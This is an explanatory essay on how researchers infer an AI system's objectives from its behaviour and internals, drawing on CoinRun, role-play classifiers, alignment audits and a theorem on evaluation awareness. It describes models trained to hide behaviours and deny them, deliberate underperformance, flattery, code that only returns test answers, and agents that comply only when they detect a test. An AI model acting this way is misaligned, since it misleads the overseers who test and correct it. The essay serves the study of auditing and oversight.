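When researchers assign a language model a role, they know its intended objective, so they can count how often a method of inference identifies that objective and compare the result with guessing. They can't score a method this way with human subjects, because they have no known objective to check against.

Researchers know only what they gave the system, such as a reward or a prompt. The system may be pursuing a different objective that worked equally well in training.

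### When the coin moved

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" called for the same behaviour on every training level. Watching the agents on those levels could not have distinguished the two objectives.

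The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different objective from the one its reward specified. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication of this result.

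An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. In a rerun described in *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it. It may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, its result could be mistaken for a moderate liking for coins.

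Moving the coin showed that the agents weren't pursuing it, but they might have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. An agent whose objective was to be at the wall would have stopped there or come back. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. This favours "go right" over "go to the wall", but an agent whose objective was to get as far as possible from its starting point would have done the same.

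In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. It could not have learned from its training whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

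More varied training greatly reduced the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. In the replication, agents that trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. Such levels give the agent a reason to learn about the coin and let an observer see what it does when the two objectives require different actions.

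A low score in a new environment can also mean that the agent has lost its skills. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be under a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid where they could calculate both, the probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9 per cent for an agent that ran to the goal's old location and about 7 per cent for one that got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation can reject the no-goal explanation only because the researchers assumed in advance how likely each goal and each fixed policy was. They acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

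### Recovering assigned motivations and beliefs

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) assigned their agents' motives. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, play characters exploring a grid of encounters and loot. A prompt gave each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the motivation and belief system from records of play. After filtering, they had 10,338 games and reserved 1,559 of them for the final test.

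The classifiers identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best classifier identified the belief system 34.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing.

Starace and Soule attribute the difference to how directly each trait affects behaviour. A character who wants wealth keeps choosing loot, so simple counts of its actions reveal the motive. But a character who helps a stranger may do so from duty, from compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep good and evil in balance. There are fewer reasons to exploit people, which may be why the classifier recognised Chaotic Evil characters 59.4 per cent of the time and Lawful Neutral ones only 23.2 per cent. Llama's safety training may also explain the gap, by making the model play evil characters in a distinctive way. The researchers give reasons to doubt this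 but don't rule it out.

Older network designs reached only 24 per cent on the same problem, and a better classifier might exceed 34 per cent, so that figure is not a limit on what behaviour can reveal. The motivation score, however, is high partly because the classifier had only four options, which did not include collecting treasure to give it away.

The labels used as correct answers are also less certain than they seem. A character's label is the profile in its prompt, and the researchers kept only games in which its actions scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with that profile. In one example, a Chaotic Evil character is offered power over helpless prisoners and reports the abuse to the authorities, an action that scored 0.9. If such behaviour counts as consistent with an evil profile, some of the classifier's errors may be reasonable readings of what the character did.

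The scores also fell when other models played the characters.

| Model playing the characters | Motivation identified (chance 25%) | Belief system identified (chance 11.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, used to train the classifiers | 100% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11.4% |

Starace and Soule describe all three lower belief scores as chance, although Mistral's is almost double chance. For the largest model, the classifier put 99 per cent of games in one category, Lawful Good. Yet a judge who didn't know which model had played found its role-play as coherent and faithful as that of the others. Its style differed, though, and the questions its characters asked about their surroundings averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model. A method that infers motives almost perfectly for one model can therefore fail on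 another that plays the same roles equally well.

### Auditing models for trained-in behaviour

In an *alignment audit*, investigators look for unwanted behaviour without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one on a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another audit that year, in which investigators who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't identify the models deliberately underperforming.

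Human audits are hard to repeat because the teams can't investigate the same model again once they know what it was hiding. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess matched the behaviour.

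| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of what the model expects users to write | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies whose opening words the investigator's tool had chosen | 51.6% |

All four rows rely on behaviour alone. In the last three, a second language model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques worked no better than conversation, partly because it rarely used them well.

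One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through conversation. But when the target model generated messages that a user might send, some of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. As in CoinRun, the investigator needed a situation in which the two candidate explanations predicted different behaviour, and the model's output suggested such a situation.

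Success also depended on how the target had been trained. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These scores are generous because wrong guesses do not lower them. An investigator that found the right behaviour could also have made nine wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues add that objectives instilled by this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that develop gradually during ordinary training, so real audits could be harder.

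Finding a behaviour also doesn't identify the objective behind it. If a model always flatters, its objective may be to win approval or to keep people using it, or it may have no objective beyond a trained habit. Even the researchers who trained the behaviour don't know which of these explanations is true.

Developers can use more evidence than an outside auditor because they have saved versions of the model from throughout its training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses these versions to break a reward signal down into a few plain-language objectives, such as conciseness. At each step, a language model examines responses whose rewards the current list explains badly and proposes new objectives. The method adds the one that most reduces the error, if it passes further checks. In tests with known objectives, the lists accounted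 for more than 90 per cent of the behaviour that the reward encouraged. In a case study of safety training, the method also found an unwanted incentive to discuss illegal acts more freely.

The method identifies what training rewarded, which may not be what the model learned to pursue. Applied to CoinRun, a perfect version would return "reach the coin".

### Systems that can recognise a test

The CoinRun researchers could test their agent by moving the coin because the agent could not respond to being in an experiment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents that can pick up clues about whether they are being tested. He calls this *evaluation awareness*. An agent has it if its behaviour depends on something correlated with testing, even without anything like conscious suspicion.

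His theorem assumes that evaluators see the agent in only a finite set of situations, that its behaviour may depend on clues about whether it is being tested, and that two different objectives, *θ* and *θ′*, produce the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent with *θ* might comply with its developers' wishes everywhere, while an agent with *θ′* might comply only in tests. Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can determine which objective the agent has.

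The proof compares the probabilities of what evaluators might record. Let *π*_*θ*(*a* | *h*, *z*) be the probability that an agent with objective *θ* takes action *a* after history *h*, given clue *z*. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's questions and the agent's answers, averaged over the clues. If

*π*_*θ*(*a* | *h*, *z*) = *π*_*θ′*(*a* | *h*, *z*)

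for every history and clue that can occur in the tests, every factor in that product is the same for both objectives. Every possible record is then equally likely under either one, and repeating the tests cannot help.

In a simulation illustrating the result, two agents cross a grid containing deadly lava, and in all 1,000 test layouts a guardrail marks the safe bridge. The first agent always avoids the lava. The second does so only when it sees plenty of guardrail, and otherwise takes a risky short cut. In tests, the first failed in 0.009 per cent of episodes and the second in 0.008 per cent. When the guardrail was missing half the time, the rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent. Santos-Grueiro wrote both agents' rules, so the simulation shows that such a pair can exist, but not that training tends to produce one.

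The theorem depends mainly on its third assumption, that two objectives match in every test and differ elsewhere. This implies almost directly that tests cannot distinguish them, whether or not the agent recognises a test. For example, "reach the coin" and "go right" matched on the training levels but differed elsewhere.

Evaluation awareness can stop the usual remedy of adding more varied tests from working. When an agent can't tell tests from ordinary use, evaluators can draw new tests from that use and will eventually find situations in which the two objectives lead to different choices. But an agent that recognizes tests may comply in each new one.

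The assumption also requires the system's behaviour to match perfectly in every test. A system that misbehaved in one test in a thousand would have about a 95 per cent chance of being caught within 3,000 independent tests. The theorem also can't be used to calculate the probability that a real system has the second objective, because that depends on how training shapes behaviour outside the tests, which the theorem doesn't cover.

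Santos-Grueiro also shows that weak clues limit the damage. Let *I* be the information, in natural units, that everything the agent observes gives it about whether it is in a test or in use, when the two are equally likely. Let *V* be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of action. Then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If the agent's only clue is right 60 per cent of the time, *I* is about 0.020, so no kind of action can be more than about 20 percentage points more common in use than in tests. An agent that complied in every test would have to comply whichever way the clue pointed, so it would also comply in use.

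Evaluators can therefore aim to make tests resemble use as closely as possible. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) likewise concludes that behaviour alone can't rule out context-dependent policies while the agent can tell tests from use. But anything the agent sees can be a clue, including the task itself, and evaluators may not notice every difference. A bound of 20 percentage points also gives little assurance if the action could cause a disaster the first time it happens.

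### What can still be predicted

Even when behaviour doesn't identify an agent's objective and beliefs, it may rule out some future decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when it does. They assume that an AI system picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. They also assume that the observer can measure this utility, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

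Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise recoveries. Suppose 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The records show what happens to people whose blood pressure was healthy without the drug. The other 60 per cent may differ from them in other ways, and nobody has seen how they respond once the drug corrects their blood pressure. The AI might believe that all of this 60 per cent would recover with a given treatment, or that none would, so it could expect a recovery rate anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent with treatment 1, and from 20 to 80 per cent with treatment 0. Since the ranges overlap, the observer can't rule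 out either choice.

If 80 per cent of patients already had healthy blood pressure, the ranges would be 80 to 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 40 to 60 per cent for treatment 0. The AI would then choose treatment 1 whatever it believed about the other patients. With these recovery rates, the observer can predict this choice whenever more than two-thirds of patients already have healthy blood pressure.

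Bellot and colleagues prove that the ranges narrow when the AI also predicts correctly in other environments where experimenters have fixed some of the relevant variables. Knowledge of causes can also narrow them. If chance alone had decided who had healthy blood pressure, and the AI knew this, the observed recovery rates would apply to everyone and treatment 1 would be the clear choice. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, without learning what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

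An observer cannot infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour, even when nothing changes. For example, the observer may want to know whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is compatible with the belief that the group makes no difference, so the observer can never establish from behaviour that the AI thinks the group matters.

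After CoinRun, the most doubtful assumption is that the observer can measure the AI's utility. Bellot and colleagues relax it by letting the AI pursue its own measure of health, which counts at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as healthy. This widens the bounds, and the condition alone can never rule out a treatment, because the AI's measure might also count every patient who didn't recover as healthy. If it counts at most 10 per cent of them, a prediction becomes possible again. In the example with 80 per cent, treatment 1 would score at least 0.9 × 80 = 72 per cent on the AI's measure. Treatment 0 would score at most 64 per cent, with 40 points from patients who recover, 4 from those who don't, and 20 from those whose response nobody has seen, so the AI would still choose treatment 1.

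These guarantees don't help with a system that recognises tests. If the variable that changes is whether the system is in a test, none of the observed cases resemble use, so every range runs from 0 to 100 per cent. To get a guarantee, the observer would need records of the system in real use, or a reason to believe that its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

### Evidence from inside the system

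Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. This could in principle distinguish two systems that behave identically in every test, if the difference between their objectives shows up in their internal states.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both kinds of evidence. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. An observer might conclude that the model's objective included collecting keys as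 well as reaching the goal square.

The researchers then trained small classifiers, called *probes*, on the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was planning. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Some of its wrong moves may therefore reflect a mistaken idea of where things are, which an observer who saw only the moves could mistake for a different objective.

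A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it as a goal. In CoinRun, for example, each agent had one part that chose actions and another, the *critic*, that learned to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Someone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but it walked through all 114 times.

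Tools that read or altered a model's activations had mixed results in the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the more effective training against confession. One tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Even accurate evidence didn't always help. One model had learned to write code that merely returned the answers needed to pass its tests. One of the tools pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

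A more basic difficulty is checking whether a tool detects what it should. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss tools meant to recognise when an AI is trying to mislead someone. To score such a tool, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deliberate deception, but the label depends on what the system believes and wants, which is what they hoped the tool would reveal.

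Researchers can train a model to misbehave in a known way without knowing its motive. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably has no plan to deceive them. A tool that identified every such model might only be detecting trained reflexes, and might miss a system that misleads people for a purpose.

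The test suggested for the dog is to watch what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers can similarly change what a language model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the system had a particular motive. They can also score an internal tool by using it to predict what a system will do in a new situation and then creating that situation. The permeable wall tested CoinRun's critic in this way. This method works only if researchers can create the situation they care about. If that situation is real use, and the system can distinguish it from a test, they can check the prediction only by monitoring the system after its release.
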